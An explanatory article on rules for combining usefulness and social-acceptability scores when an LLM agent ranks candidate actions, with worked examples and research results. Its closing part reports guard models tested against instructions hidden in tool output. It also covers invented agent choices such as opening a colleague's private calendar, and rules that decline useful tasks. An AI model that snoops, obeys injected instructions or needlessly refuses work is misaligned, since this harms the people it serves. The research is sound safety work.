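# How to combine usefulness and social acceptability when ranking a language model agent's actions

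## What is being ranked, and what do the two scores measure?

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model (a neural network that continues text) to carry out a task over several steps. At each step, the program describes the situation to the model, the model writes what to do next, and the program does it, for example by typing a command, sending a message or opening a file. Many agents collect several proposals, called candidate actions, before acting, and then need a way to choose among them.

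Ranking candidate actions only by how much they help the task can favor lying and snooping, which often work. Since about 2021, researchers have experimented with giving each candidate two scores. The task score estimates how much the action will help with the assigned task. The norm score estimates how socially acceptable the action is, with higher numbers for more acceptable actions. It usually comes from a separate model, the norm model, which reads a short description of the action. A combining rule then uses both scores to choose one action. The agent carries it out, looks at the result and repeats the process with new candidates.

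The rule for combining the scores can be simple. An agent could multiply them, discard every action below a minimum norm score, rank by norm score first and usefulness second, or take a weighted average. Given the same candidates and scores, these four rules can lead the same agent to choose four different actions, even though the rules seem similar.

Usefulness and acceptability are separate properties. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 12,000 short stories, each of which gives a person an intention and two ways to fulfil it, one that observes a norm (an unspoken rule of conduct) and one that breaks it. James, for instance, wants to tire out his border collie, and he can walk her for an hour on her leash or let her run loose. The researchers had a language model write norm-observing actions, and human judges rated separately whether each action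 met the intention and whether it respected the norm. The plain model averaged 0.85 on intention but only 0.69 on the norm. Re-ranking the generated actions by how well they satisfied the story's constraints raised the norm score to 0.86 without lowering the intention score (0.88). The model's candidates therefore already included more acceptable actions that were just as useful. The stories, however, were written so that an acceptable way to reach the goal always existed. The choice of combining rule starts to matter when the most useful candidate and the most acceptable one are different actions.

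### Re-ranking compared with changing the reward

A more common way to make an agent behave is to change the reward it learns from. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Designers can add a penalty for violations to that reward. Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, did so in a small grid world where reaching the exit earned 100 points. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, supplied an extra reward between −10 and 10 for events along the way, such as breaking a vase. The agent ran into the vase 215 times in 300 evaluation episodes after ordinary training, and never after training with the extra reward.

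Re-ranking does not change the reward. The norm model judges the candidate actions after the agent proposes them and before it acts, so an operator can quickly tighten the standard without retraining the agent. But the norm model has to judge each action from its description, before its consequences are known. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on text adventure games in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* Policy shaping, which adjusts the agent's action values with an outside signal but leaves its reward unchanged, prevented more immoral actions than penalties in the reward. The researchers still credited reward penalties with one fundamental advantage, because an action's consequences are visible by the time the reward arrives.

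One can also intervene earlier than either. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained the network that generates the candidate actions and gave less weight to examples of bad behaviour, so that it would propose fewer objectionable actions. This approach can be used with a combining rule, which is still needed to choose among the remaining candidates.

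### What can serve as a task score

At least four quantities can fill the role, and they live on different scales.

| Task score | What the number is | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The probability that a language model gives to the text of the action | 0 to 1 (its logarithm: minus infinity to 0) |
| Q-value | A reinforcement learning agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from the action | Any real number, in the units of the reward |
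| Chance of success | An estimated probability that the action will achieve its aim | 0 to 1 |
| Rating | A number that a model writes when asked how useful the action is | Whatever the prompt sets, for example 1 to 10 |

Likelihood is easy to obtain because a language model computes it when writing candidate actions, but it is the measure furthest from usefulness. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole action is the product of these. This measures how natural the action looks as the next line of text. It also falls as the action's description gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.8 each give 0.107, while twenty give 0.012, so a long description of a sensible action can score lower than a short description of a poor one. Designers sometimes pair likelihood with an estimated chance of success, as in SayCan,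 a robot controller that multiplies the two.

A Q-value is much closer to what one wants because it includes benefits that come many steps later, but its units are arbitrary. Wang gave a reward of 100 for reaching the exit. Dividing every reward in that world by 100 would make the Q-values a hundred times smaller without changing which behaviour is best. A chance of success has a natural scale but leaves out how much the success is worth. A rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular frequency or amount of reward, and rewording the prompt may change it.

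### What can serve as a norm score

One family of norm models learns from the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It holds more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. The everyday morality part, which matters most here, has about 10,000 scenarios of one or two sentences written by crowdworkers and about 11,000 longer ones from Reddit. In each, a first-person narrator describes doing something, and the classifier learns to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done it. The classifier outputs the probability that the action is wrong, so the norm score is one minus that probability.

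In this dataset, the alternative to "clearly wrong" is "not clearly wrong", which covers both saving a drowning child and buttering toast. A high norm score from such a classifier therefore means that it detected nothing clearly wrong with the action, not that the action is good.

ETHICS can also be used to produce a different kind of score. Its well-being section contains pairs of scenarios that people ranked by pleasantness, and a model trained on them outputs a single number for each scenario. Only the order of those numbers matters in training, so they have no fixed zero or unit, and a score of 3.1 is meaningful only in comparison with another scenario's score.

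The other widely used norm model is Delphi, developed at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). Delphi classifies a description of an everyday situation as positive, discretionary (up to the individual) or negative, and writes a short verdict such as "it's rude". The probabilities it assigns to the three classes, which sum to 1, are more useful to an agent designer. Ammanabrolu and colleagues call these classes good, neutral and bad.

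The designer then has to turn Delphi's three probabilities into one norm score. Suppose that for checking a shared calendar, Delphi returned 0.10 for good, 0.85 for neutral and 0.05 for bad (invented figures). The norm score would be 0.10 if the designer used the probability of "good", but 0.95 if they used one minus the probability of "bad". The second method is usually more sensible because most of what an office agent does is neutral, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues used it to weight their training examples. Delphi's accuracy also supports this choice. On held-out test examples, it picked the right class out of three 79.6% of the time, but 92.7% of the time when good and neutral were merged. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the unclear boundary between those two classes. For example, eating apples is a good thing to do, but Delphi classifies it as neutral.

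Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains about 1.67 million examples. About 1.45 million derive from Social Chemistry, a corpus of 292,000 rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about situations from two Reddit forums (one where people ask whether they behaved badly), an advice column and a set of short stories. Another 144,000 come from Moral Stories, about 28,000 from a corpus of offensive social media posts and about 21,000 from the short everyday scenarios in ETHICS. The last 28,000 or so are comparisons between two situations, used for a secondary mode of Delphi that does not matter for scoring single actions. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the examples by rephrasing statements as questions, attaching context to bare actions and negating rules of thumb, so the bank contains far fewer independent human judgements than examples.

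The crowdworkers who made those judgements were mainly educated, white and in the United States, according to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Delphi correctly labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it unclean and offensive. An agent that relied on Delphi's judgements while scheduling meetings across three continents would inherit gaps like this one.

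Delphi's developers present it as a descriptive model that predicts what people would judge, not one that lays down what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a model which generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms, whatever its makers intend. Whether or not that objection is fair to a research demo, it seems hard to escape when an agent uses the model to rank its own actions, because the model's predictions then determine what the agent does. A designer who includes Delphi in a combining rule has adopted the crowdworkers' views as the agent's standard of conduct and should be willing to defend that choice.

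The remaining option is to ask a general-purpose language model for a rating. Wang prompted GPT-3.5 to act as "a socially and morally aware person" and rate events from −10 to 10, then compared its ratings with those of 15 people. The model's rating matched the human average or fell within the human spread for every event except eating in public, which the model rated as eating in a restaurant and some of the people rated as eating on a bus. Adding 10 and dividing by 20 puts these ratings on a 0-to-1 scale, so the −3 for breaking a vase becomes a norm score of 0.35.

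The bus and restaurant examples suggest a limitation of all norm models, which score a description of an action. Emelin and colleagues' classifier distinguished norm-observing actions from norm-breaking ones with 84% accuracy when it was given only the action, 92% when it was also given the relevant norm, and 99% when it was also given the situation, the intention and the consequences. The last figure is partly an artefact, because the story writers tended to give bad actions bad endings. In the text games of *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, the norm model was given only the word "I" followed by the command. "I open the calendar" and "I open her private calendar with a borrowed password" can describe the same event but would probably get very different scores.

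### Three things that 0.7 can mean

If a norm model gives an action a score of 0.7, that number could mean any of three different things. People who build agents tend to treat it as a measurement of how acceptable the action is.

A score of 0.7 could express the model's confidence. The action is then either acceptable or unacceptable, and the model puts the probability that it is acceptable at 70%. An ETHICS classifier produces this kind of score. Hendrycks and colleagues had several workers relabel each scenario, discarded scenarios with low agreement and avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment. The classifier was therefore trained on few if any actions that really divide people, so a middling score most likely reflects its own uncertainty. The score can be taken at face value only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the actions it scores at 0.7 are in fact acceptable.

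The acceptability score could also be the share of people who approve. For example, a model might predict with full confidence that seven out of ten colleagues would be fine with an action. A model can learn such shares if its training data preserve disagreement between people. Delphi's score is probably in between. Each of its training examples has a single label, so its output is formally a confidence, but where different workers judged similar situations differently, the probability should move towards the split among them.

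Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed each of 210 scenes from text games to five crowdworkers. Pairs of workers agreed 83% of the time on whether the action was good or bad. If every scene had divided people seven to three, pairs would have agreed only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so on average the scenes were less contested than that. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.30. This is too much disagreement to dismiss as noise in the labels, and a confidence score can't represent it.

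The third possibility is that the score measures mildness. Everyone agrees that the action breaches a norm, and the model also gives this a high probability, but a score of 0.7 means that the breach is small. Prompted ratings work this way, since −3 for a vase and −10 for a death show how bad each is. Classifier probabilities don't measure mildness, so a classifier that gives a probability near 1 that pushing into a queue is wrong, and the same probability that arson is wrong, will give both a norm score near 0.

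Severity is hard to measure consistently, though. The annotators of the text games had graded each immoral act from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. Ammanabrolu and colleagues' crowdworkers matched the original good-or-bad label 67% of the time, but matched the full label, which adds who was affected and how severely, only 24% of the time, so the researchers dropped severity from their main measure. Scales with a minimum score also cause trouble. In Wang's experiment, GPT-3.5's ratings for breaking ten vases add up to −30, while its rating for killing one person is −10, so adding the ratings makes the killing rank as less bad. When Wang asked the same model to compare the two outcomes directly, it chose the broken vases as the better outcome.

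Readers and designers can easily slide from one reading of a score to another without noticing. During exploration, Wang's agent had a 30% chance of avoiding an action rated −3, which turns a grade of badness into a frequency of avoidance. A minimum norm score of 0.5 is also a different policy under each reading. It could admit actions that are more likely than not to be acceptable, actions that a majority approves of, or actions whose breach is at most moderate. The sensible response to a low score differs too. If the model is unsure, the agent can gather more information or check with a person. If people are split, it matters who objects, and the colleague whose calendar is at stake surely counts for more than a bystander. If the breach is mild, an important enough task may justify it.

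### The four rules and a running example

Write t(a) for the task score of a candidate a and n(a) for its norm score. The four rules are then:

- Product rule: choose the candidate with the highest t(a) × n(a).
- Hard threshold: discard every candidate with n(a) < c, where c is a cut-off, then choose the highest t(a) among the rest.
- Lexicographic ordering: choose the candidate with the highest n(a), and use t(a) only to break ties.
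- Weighted sum: choose the candidate with the highest (1 − w) × t(a) + w × n(a), where w is the weight on norms, between 0 and 1.

The product rule and the lexicographic ordering have no constants to set, but someone has to choose c for the threshold and w for the weighted sum. No published experiment appears to compare all four rules on one benchmark, so claims about how they differ are based on algebra and on separate experiments with one or two of them.

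An invented case shows how far apart they can land. An office agent has to find out when a colleague is free for a meeting, and it comes up with four candidates:

- A: open her private calendar with a borrowed password.
- B: ask her.
- C: email the whole team about her whereabouts.
- D: decline the task.

The scores below are made up for illustration, and both run from 0 to 1. The threshold uses c = 0.5 and the weighted sum uses w = 0.2.

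| Candidate | Task score | Norm score | Product | Passes threshold? | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | no | 0.78 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | yes | 0.67 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | yes | 0.68 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | yes | 0.24 |

The product rule picks B, at 0.57, because B is the only candidate that does reasonably well on both scores. The threshold rule removes A, then ranks the rest by task score alone. C has the highest task score of those left, so the agent emails the whole team, even though asking her is nearly as useful and far more considerate.

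Lexicographic ordering picks D because declining beats asking by 0.04 on the norm score, which it compares first, even though asking is ahead by 0.55 on the task score. The weighted sum picks A, at 0.78, so the agent breaks into the calendar. With w = 0.2, each point of task score counts four times as much as a point of norm score. A's task score is 0.30 higher than B's, which adds 0.24 to A's total relative to B's, while its norm score is 0.65 lower, which subtracts only 0.13.

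Each of the four choices, A, B, C and D, is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If the agent had also proposed asking her assistant, with scores of 0.55 and 0.90, none of the four rules would have selected that action at any cut-off or weight, because asking her directly scores higher on both.

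## What does multiplying the two scores assume?

The best-known use of the product rule is in robotics. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, which connects a language model to a kitchen robot at Google. The language model could explain how to clean up a spill, but it couldn't detect whether a sponge was in view. The robot had a fixed list of short skills, such as finding a sponge or putting down a can, and no way to choose which to do next. SayCan gives each skill two probabilities, multiplies them and executes the skill with the highest product. It then adds that skill to the plan so far and scores the whole list again, until "done" has the highest product.

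### Where the multiplication comes from

Suppose someone asks the robot for an apple. For each skill, SayCan needs the probability that trying it now will make progress on the request. The attempt can succeed or fail, so:

P(progress) = P(success) × P(progress, given success) + P(failure) × P(progress, given failure)

A value function estimates P(success) from what the robot currently observes. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the skill and 0 otherwise, so its output is in principle the chance of completing the skill. For P(progress, given success), they used the probability that the language model gives to the skill's name as the next step. They set P(progress, given failure) to zero because they assumed that a failed skill makes no progress. The second half of the sum disappears, which leaves:

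P(progress) = P(success) × P(right next step)

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the apple" a score of 0.6, but the value function gives it only 0.1 because no apple is in view. The product is 0.06. If "find an apple" gets 0.3 from the language model and 0.9 from the value function, its product is 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first.

Setting the failure term to zero is reasonable for a robot, since a robot that fails to grasp an apple can't bring it to anyone. The derivation also assumes that the language model can judge the right next step without seeing the room. This assumption is less safe, because, as Ahn and colleagues note, the best skill changes if the robot is already holding an apple.

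The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen. Three people judged whether each plan could fulfil the instruction, and a plan counted as correct if at least two of them said it could. SayCan planned correctly 84% of the time, compared with 67% when it used the language model's probability without the value functions. The success rate rose most, from 18% to 64%, on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, which the language model had no information about. It rose from 73% to 100% on requests for a single skill, and stayed at 93% on 15 instructions that spelled out the task in plain structured language. This suggests that a second factor helps most when it contains information that the first one lacks, which is also the best reason to add a norm score.

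### The hand-set numbers

The trained value functions' outputs had to be rescaled before they could be used as probabilities. For picking things up, the outputs ran from about 0.2 when the skill was impossible to about 0.5 when it succeeded. Ahn and colleagues subtracted 0.2, divided by 0.3 and clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1, so a raw value of 0.35 became 0.5. They gave "put down the object" a fixed value of 1.0 because the language model already placed putting down after picking up in a sequence. They gave "done" a fixed value of 0.1 so that the robot would stop when nothing else was feasible.

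These constants affect what the robot does. With "done" at 0.1 and "put down" at 1.0, the robot stops only if the language model assigns stopping more than ten times the probability of putting the object down. An office agent that can decline a task or ask its user for help raises the same problem, because someone has to choose scores for those options.

### What later systems did with the product

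Some successors to SayCan kept the product but changed its inputs. SayCan scores every skill on its list, which is impractical when an agent has thousands of possible actions. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) therefore had the language model generate a few likely actions and ranked only those by the product, much as a language model agent would rank its own candidates.

*SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) added a third factor, an estimate of how close an action brings the plan to its goal. In a grid world with locked doors, the language model Vicuna alone produced 62 successful plans out of 100. Multiplying by feasibility raised that to 81, and including the third factor raised it to 88. The feasibility score also corrected an error in the third factor, which tended to be high for "done task" even when the task was unfinished, because plans end with that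 action.

The same mechanism can do harm. Hazra and colleagues also tested the planners on harder versions of their tasks, with, for example, unfamiliar colours or extra blocks. On the task of putting blocks in bowls, another language model, Flan-T5, succeeded on 94 of 100 plans by itself. Multiplying by feasibility cut this to 26, and adding payoff cut it to 18. The researchers suspected that the added models did not generalise to the new conditions. When scores are multiplied, one factor that is wrongly close to zero can keep the right action from being chosen, however strongly the other factors favour it.

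In *Grounded Decoding*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023) moved the multiplication to single tokens, so that the robot's limits shape each instruction as the language model writes it. They explicitly assumed that the user's instruction and the state of the world are independent, both in general and given the text of the plan, and that all plans are equally probable beforehand. These are strong assumptions. In an office, the first would mean that what people ask for has nothing to do with their situation.

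*Semantic Skill Grounding for Embodied Instruction-Following in Cross-Domain Environments* (Shin, Kim et al., 2024) uses a separate model to check whether a proposed skill is executable, instead of multiplying scores. If the skill isn't executable, the model outputs the reason and the planner breaks the skill into smaller ones. This system completed more household tasks than SayCan, but it also organised its skills differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the multiplication.

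### From "will succeed" to "is acceptable"

A designer could replace the chance of success with a norm score and keep multiplying. The result then has a different meaning. For any action:

P(useful and acceptable) = P(useful) × P(acceptable, given that it is useful)

If usefulness and acceptability are independent, the last term is P(acceptable), and the product rule chooses the action most likely to be both useful and acceptable. In the calendar example, asking the colleague has a task score of 0.60 and a norm score of 0.95, so there is a 57% chance that it works and is acceptable.

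Multiplying the two scores assumes independence, which means that for any single candidate, finding out whether the action is useful would tell you nothing more about whether it is acceptable. Useful actions can still be more or less polite than useless ones across the whole list, because each candidate has its own two scores. Suppose the agent could send someone to knock on the colleague's door. If she is free, the visit works and nobody minds. If she is on a call, it fails and annoys her. With an even chance of each, both scores are 0.5 and the product is 0.25, but the true probability that the visit is both useful and acceptable is 0.5. The product can also be too high. If an action works only when it exposes something private, the true probability is zero, whatever the product is.

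Assuming independence can cause only a limited error. If a task score t and a norm score n are both accurate probabilities, the chance that an action is both useful and acceptable lies between t + n − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two scores. For opening the private calendar, with scores of 0.90 and 0.30, that chance is between 0.20 and 0.30. For asking the colleague, it is between 0.55 and 0.60. Asking therefore ranks higher however usefulness and acceptability are related. The independence assumption can change the ranking of two actions only when their ranges overlap.

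All of this assumes that the norm score is a probability. If it instead measures how mild a breach is, the product is a usefulness score discounted for bad behaviour rather than a probability. The designer then needs some other reason to think the discount is the right size.

A bigger problem is that SayCan gives a failed skill zero value because it achieves nothing, whereas an unacceptable action may still achieve the task. The borrowed password, for example, does open the calendar. Setting the value of that outcome to zero is a moral choice by the designer, and the derivation for robots doesn't justify it.

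Multiplying the two scores assumes that a useful action that wrongs someone is exactly as bad as a polite action that does not help, since both score zero. That may not be the right moral choice. Suppose an office agent can either open a private calendar (usefulness 0.90, acceptability 0.30) or decline the task (0.05 and 0.99). The products are 0.27 and 0.05, so the agent opens the calendar. If a wrong subtracted as much as an acceptable success added, opening the calendar would score 0.27 − 0.70 = −0.43 and declining would score 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, so the agent would decline. The product cannot rank an action below doing nothing, because multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result.

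No published system appears to put a learned social-norm score into a SayCan-style product. The closest is Grounded Decoding, which used safety and preference factors that Huang and colleagues wrote by hand. In a simulated packing task, the safety factor was close to zero for instructions that mentioned a knife or a red box, which stood for hazards, and close to one for the rest. The preference factor was 0.5 for instructions that mentioned a user's preferred objects and 0.1 for the others. On a picnic-packing task with both factors, plus one for feasibility, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials when it chose tokens one at a time. The language model alone succeeded in 20% of trials, but it also lacked the feasibility factor, so the result doesn't show how much the safety factor contributed. Checking instructions for forbidden words is also much easier than scoring social acceptability.

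The parts needed for a learned version exist. *GRACE* (2024), for example, uses a language model and people's explanations to score the social appropriateness of household robot actions such as vacuuming or serving food. Whether multiplying such scores by usefulness scores would work well is still conjecture.

### What the product trades

The product rule ranks actions in the same order as log t + log n, because that sum equals log(t × n) and a logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises. Hazra and colleagues write their own score as a logarithm in this way. The effect of changing a score therefore depends on the ratio between its old and new values, not the difference. Halving the norm score from 0.90 to 0.45 lowers the sum by exactly as much as halving it from 0.02 to 0.01.

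When the two scores are multiplied, an action with a norm score of 0.3 ranks above one with 0.95 if its task score is more than 0.95 / 0.3 ≈ 3.17 times as high. A designer who finds this too lenient can raise the norm score to a power. If t is the task score and n is the norm score, the logarithm of t × n² is log t + 2 log n, so the exponent acts as a weight on the norm score. Multiplying every norm score by 2 would not change the ranking, because every action's product would double.

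| Norm score of the less acceptable action | Task score needed against a norm score of 0.95 | The same with the norm score squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.6 times as high | 2.5 times |
| 0.30 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.10 | 9.5 times | 90 times |
| 0.01 | 95 times | 9,025 times |

How strict this is depends on the alternatives. If the acceptable action has a task score of 0.60 and scores can't exceed 1, another action can be at most 1.67 times as useful, and it will rank lower if its norm score is below 0.57. If the only acceptable action is to decline, with a task score of 0.05, another action can be up to 20 times as useful and can rank higher with a norm score just above 0.05.

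So the product rule is strict when a good alternative exists and lenient when none does. People judge small breaches similarly. Most would forgive someone for interrupting a meeting if there was no other way to deliver an urgent message. But the rule is just as lenient toward serious wrongs unless their norm scores are very low, and a classifier with only moderate confidence that an action is wrong won't score it that low.

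Only a score at or near zero works as a veto. But if every candidate has a factor of exactly zero, all the products are zero and the rule can't rank them. Huang and colleagues gave hazardous instructions a tiny positive number for this reason.

### Multiplying in text games

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct experiments on multiplying task and norm signals. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error to play text games, choosing from a list of permitted commands at each step. They were not language model agents, but the problem of combining the two signals was the same.

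The norm model was a classifier that members of the same group had trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so the character's identity labels each action. The classifier reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text without further training. For each description of an action, it outputs two logits, which are raw scores that can be positive or negative. One is the score for the action being normative (in line with social norms), and the other is the score for it not being normative. The norm margin is the first logit minus the second, so it is positive when the "normative" score is higher.

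Al Nahian and colleagues built three games in which good behaviour has a different price:

- In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game. Helping teammates is optional and costs no reward, and so is interrupting them.
- In Superhero World, the player has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber is the short route. Doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender takes longer.
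- In Clerk World, a post office worker earns rewards for stamping forms. Each time the worker helps or talks to someone, the reward for one randomly chosen form is lost.

The baseline agent learned from the game's reward alone. Two others, GG-pos and GG-mix, multiplied that reward by a norm signal during training. GG-pos used the "normative" logit, and GG-mix used the norm margin. GG-shaped left the reward unchanged and multiplied each available action's logit by its norm margin. It then sampled an action at random, with higher adjusted logits making an action more likely to be chosen. Of the three agents that used a norm signal, GG-shaped is the closest to re-ranking a list of candidates.

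The researchers trained each agent five times in each world and averaged the results.

| World | Baseline | GG-pos and GG-mix (reward multiplied) | GG-shaped (action logits multiplied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Full reward, skips the optional good deeds | Full reward; about 40% normative actions for GG-pos | Full reward, about 40% normative actions |
| Superhero | Full reward, prefers the violent route | Full reward, almost always the peaceful route | Full reward, the peaceful route more often than not |
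| Clerk | Highest reward, almost no help | Almost no help | Much more help, about 40% of the maximum observed score |

Multiplying the reward worked well in Superhero World, where both routes lead to the same prize and the norm signal makes the peaceful one worth more. It failed in Clerk World. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the norm signal did not make up for the reward lost by helping. A simpler possible reason is that multiplication can't make an unrewarded good deed attractive. Helping a customer earns no reward from the game, and zero times any norm signal is zero. But this can't fully explain the failure, because GG-pos took many normative actions in Playground World, where helping also earned no reward.

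The way the researchers counted actions may be part of the explanation. They defined task actions as those needed for the shortest solution, and normative actions as all others except those that make the player fail. Read literally, this definition counts waiting around, or even interrupting a teammate, as normative. In Superhero World they used a better measure, comparing normative actions with non-normative ones, so those results deserve more weight.

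GG-shaped was the only agent that gave up much reward to help people. By the researchers' count, it was two to six times as normative as the others in Clerk World. They describe this as handling a complicated trade-off well. An employer who needed the forms stamped might disagree, since the clerk lost more than half of the available score and nobody had chosen the size of that loss in advance. The researchers say that scaling the classifier's output would adjust it. In their formula, however, doubling every norm margin doubles every adjusted logit, which makes the agent's choice less random without changing the order of the actions.

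### The same action in different words

The classifier judges descriptions, so Al Nahian and colleagues tried to keep their own wording out of the experiment. They asked 50 crowdworkers to describe what a character in each role would be doing, and kept three descriptions for every command. Each time an agent acted, it normally got one of the three at random.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GG-mix on one set of descriptions at a time. In Superhero World, two of the sets produced an agent that strongly preferred the peaceful route. With the third set, the agent mixed peaceful and violent actions because the classifier had misclassified some of the descriptions. The game, reward and learning method stayed the same, so changing the wording was enough to change how the agent behaved.

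The classifier's average scores show that it had little information to work with. Its normalised confidence for shooting the robbers was 0.324 for "normative" and 0.289 for "not normative". For persuading them to surrender, it was 0.309 and 0.294, so the classifier rated shooting as slightly more normative. It rated annoying one's teammates as clearly normative, at 0.345 against 0.218. Walking south had the worst margin of any action in the set, at 0.279 against 0.365.

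Multiplying the two scores does not correct these mistakes, so they affect which action is chosen. A language model agent that writes its own action descriptions is vulnerable to them too.

### When two negatives make a positive

GG-shaped's formula has a further weakness. What follows is a derivation from the published formula, and Al Nahian and colleagues do not report it as a finding. The formula is:

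adjusted logit = task logit × norm margin

Suppose an action has a task logit of −2, so the agent's network rates it as a poor move, and a norm margin of −1, so the classifier classifies it as unacceptable. The adjusted logit is (−2) × (−1) = +2, so the formula promotes the action even though both scores are negative.

A good action with a task logit of +2 and a norm margin of +0.5 has an adjusted logit of only +1. An agent choosing between this action and the bad one would take the bad one 1.8% of the time before the adjustment and 73% of the time after it.

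The fault affects every action with a negative task logit, not just those that both scores reject, because a better norm margin then lowers the product. An action with a task logit of −2 gets −2 if its norm margin is +1 and −6 if its margin is +3, so the more acceptable it is, the less likely the agent is to choose it. A negative task logit doesn't necessarily mean that the action is bad, because only the differences between logits affect the original probabilities.

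It isn't clear how often this happened in the experiments. GG-shaped trained with the multiplication in place, so its network could have learned to produce logits that avoided the problem. An agent that got the formula only after training would have had no chance to adapt to it.

A similar mistake is easy to make with logarithms. *CAPE* (2022), which used SayCan as a baseline, describes SayCan's score as the log probability multiplied by the affordance (the chance that the skill will succeed). This may be loose wording, since SayCan's published algorithm multiplies ordinary probabilities. Taken literally, it would reverse the effect of the affordance. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so if two skills both had a log probability of −1, the robot would prefer one with a 10% chance of success, which would score −0.1, to one with a 90% chance, which would score −0.9.

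Converting both scores to probabilities before multiplying them fixes this problem. Adding the logarithms of those probabilities is equivalent. In the example with two actions, norm margins of +0.5 and −1 correspond to probabilities of 0.62 and 0.27 that the action is normative. Multiplying the agent's original probabilities by these values and rescaling the results to sum to 1 reduces the bad action's probability from 1.8% to 0.8%.

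## What does a hard acceptability threshold gain and lose?

Under the product rule, a useful enough action can outrank a more acceptable one unless the more useful action's norm score is close to zero. A hard threshold prevents this by discarding every candidate whose norm score is below the cut-off. In the calendar example, it rules out opening the private calendar, however useful that would be.

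A hard threshold suits rules that people treat as absolute. An employer who forbids staff to read each other's private calendars usually means the ban to apply even when the reason is an important meeting. The designer also only has to choose the cut-off, without deciding how much usefulness makes up for a given amount of rudeness.

### A filter and a large penalty

Some agents delete the candidates that fail. Others keep them on the list and subtract a large fixed amount from their task scores. Hendrycks and colleagues used a penalty of this kind for their text games:

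adjusted Q-value = Q-value − γ × (1 if the immorality score is above τ, otherwise 0)

Here γ is the size of the penalty, which they set to 10, and τ is the cut-off, which they set to 0.39. Their classifier scores immorality, so higher is worse, and this cut-off corresponds to a norm score of 0.61.

A flagged action can still rank first under this formula if its Q-value is more than 10 above that of every unflagged action. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 10 as large enough to effectively ban flagged actions in their games. In Wang's grid world, however, reaching the exit earned 100 points, so the Q-values of two actions could easily differ by more than 10, and the penalty would only mildly discourage flagged actions.

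The agent samples its actions in proportion to their weights instead of always taking the one with the highest Q-value. Each action's weight is e raised to the power of its Q-value. Subtracting 10 from the Q-value therefore divides the weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while a filter would set it to zero. The difference hardly matters when at least one decent candidate remains.

The choice between a filter and a penalty matters a great deal when every candidate fails. The filter returns an empty list, so the agent has no action to take. The penalty lowers every Q-value by 10 and divides every weight by the same factor of about 22,000, so the probabilities don't change and the agent behaves as if it had no norm model. Suppose an office agent's only two candidate actions are to open a colleague's private calendar (task score 0.90, norm score 0.30) and to read her private messages (task score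 0.95, norm score 0.05). Both fail and receive the same penalty, so reading her messages ranks higher because it is slightly more useful.

### What to do when nothing passes

A filter therefore needs a fallback. The simplest is to decline the task, which a designer can add to every list of candidate actions so that at least one always passes. But declining is safest before the agent has started work. If the agent cancels a colleague's old meeting and then declines to book the new one, it leaves her worse off than if it had done nothing.

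The agent can also ask a person who can judge the situation to decide. Answering takes that person's time, and people who get a question at every tenth step may start approving everything.

Alternatively, the agent can propose other actions. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for keeping a learning agent within limits, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) describe one that draws new actions from the agent until a safety model accepts one. They warn that the repeated sampling takes time and may reduce the reward. Without a limit on attempts, it may also never end.

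*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a version that limits the number of attempts. A guard model labels each planned action "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An "update" comes with a written explanation of what is wrong, which the agent uses to revise its plan. If the agent runs out of attempts, the run ends without carrying out the last proposal.

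They compared it with ToolSafe, a system whose guard rates each action's safety and applies a fixed threshold. When an action fails the threshold, ToolSafe gives the agent a general hint to try something safer. In one set of tests, an attacker had hidden instructions in the output of a tool the agent was using. The figures below are for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed |
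|---|---|---|
| No guard | 88.7% | 36.4% |
| ToolSafe | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| TRIAD with ToolSafe's guard | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| TRIAD with its own guard | 6.1% | 81.3% |

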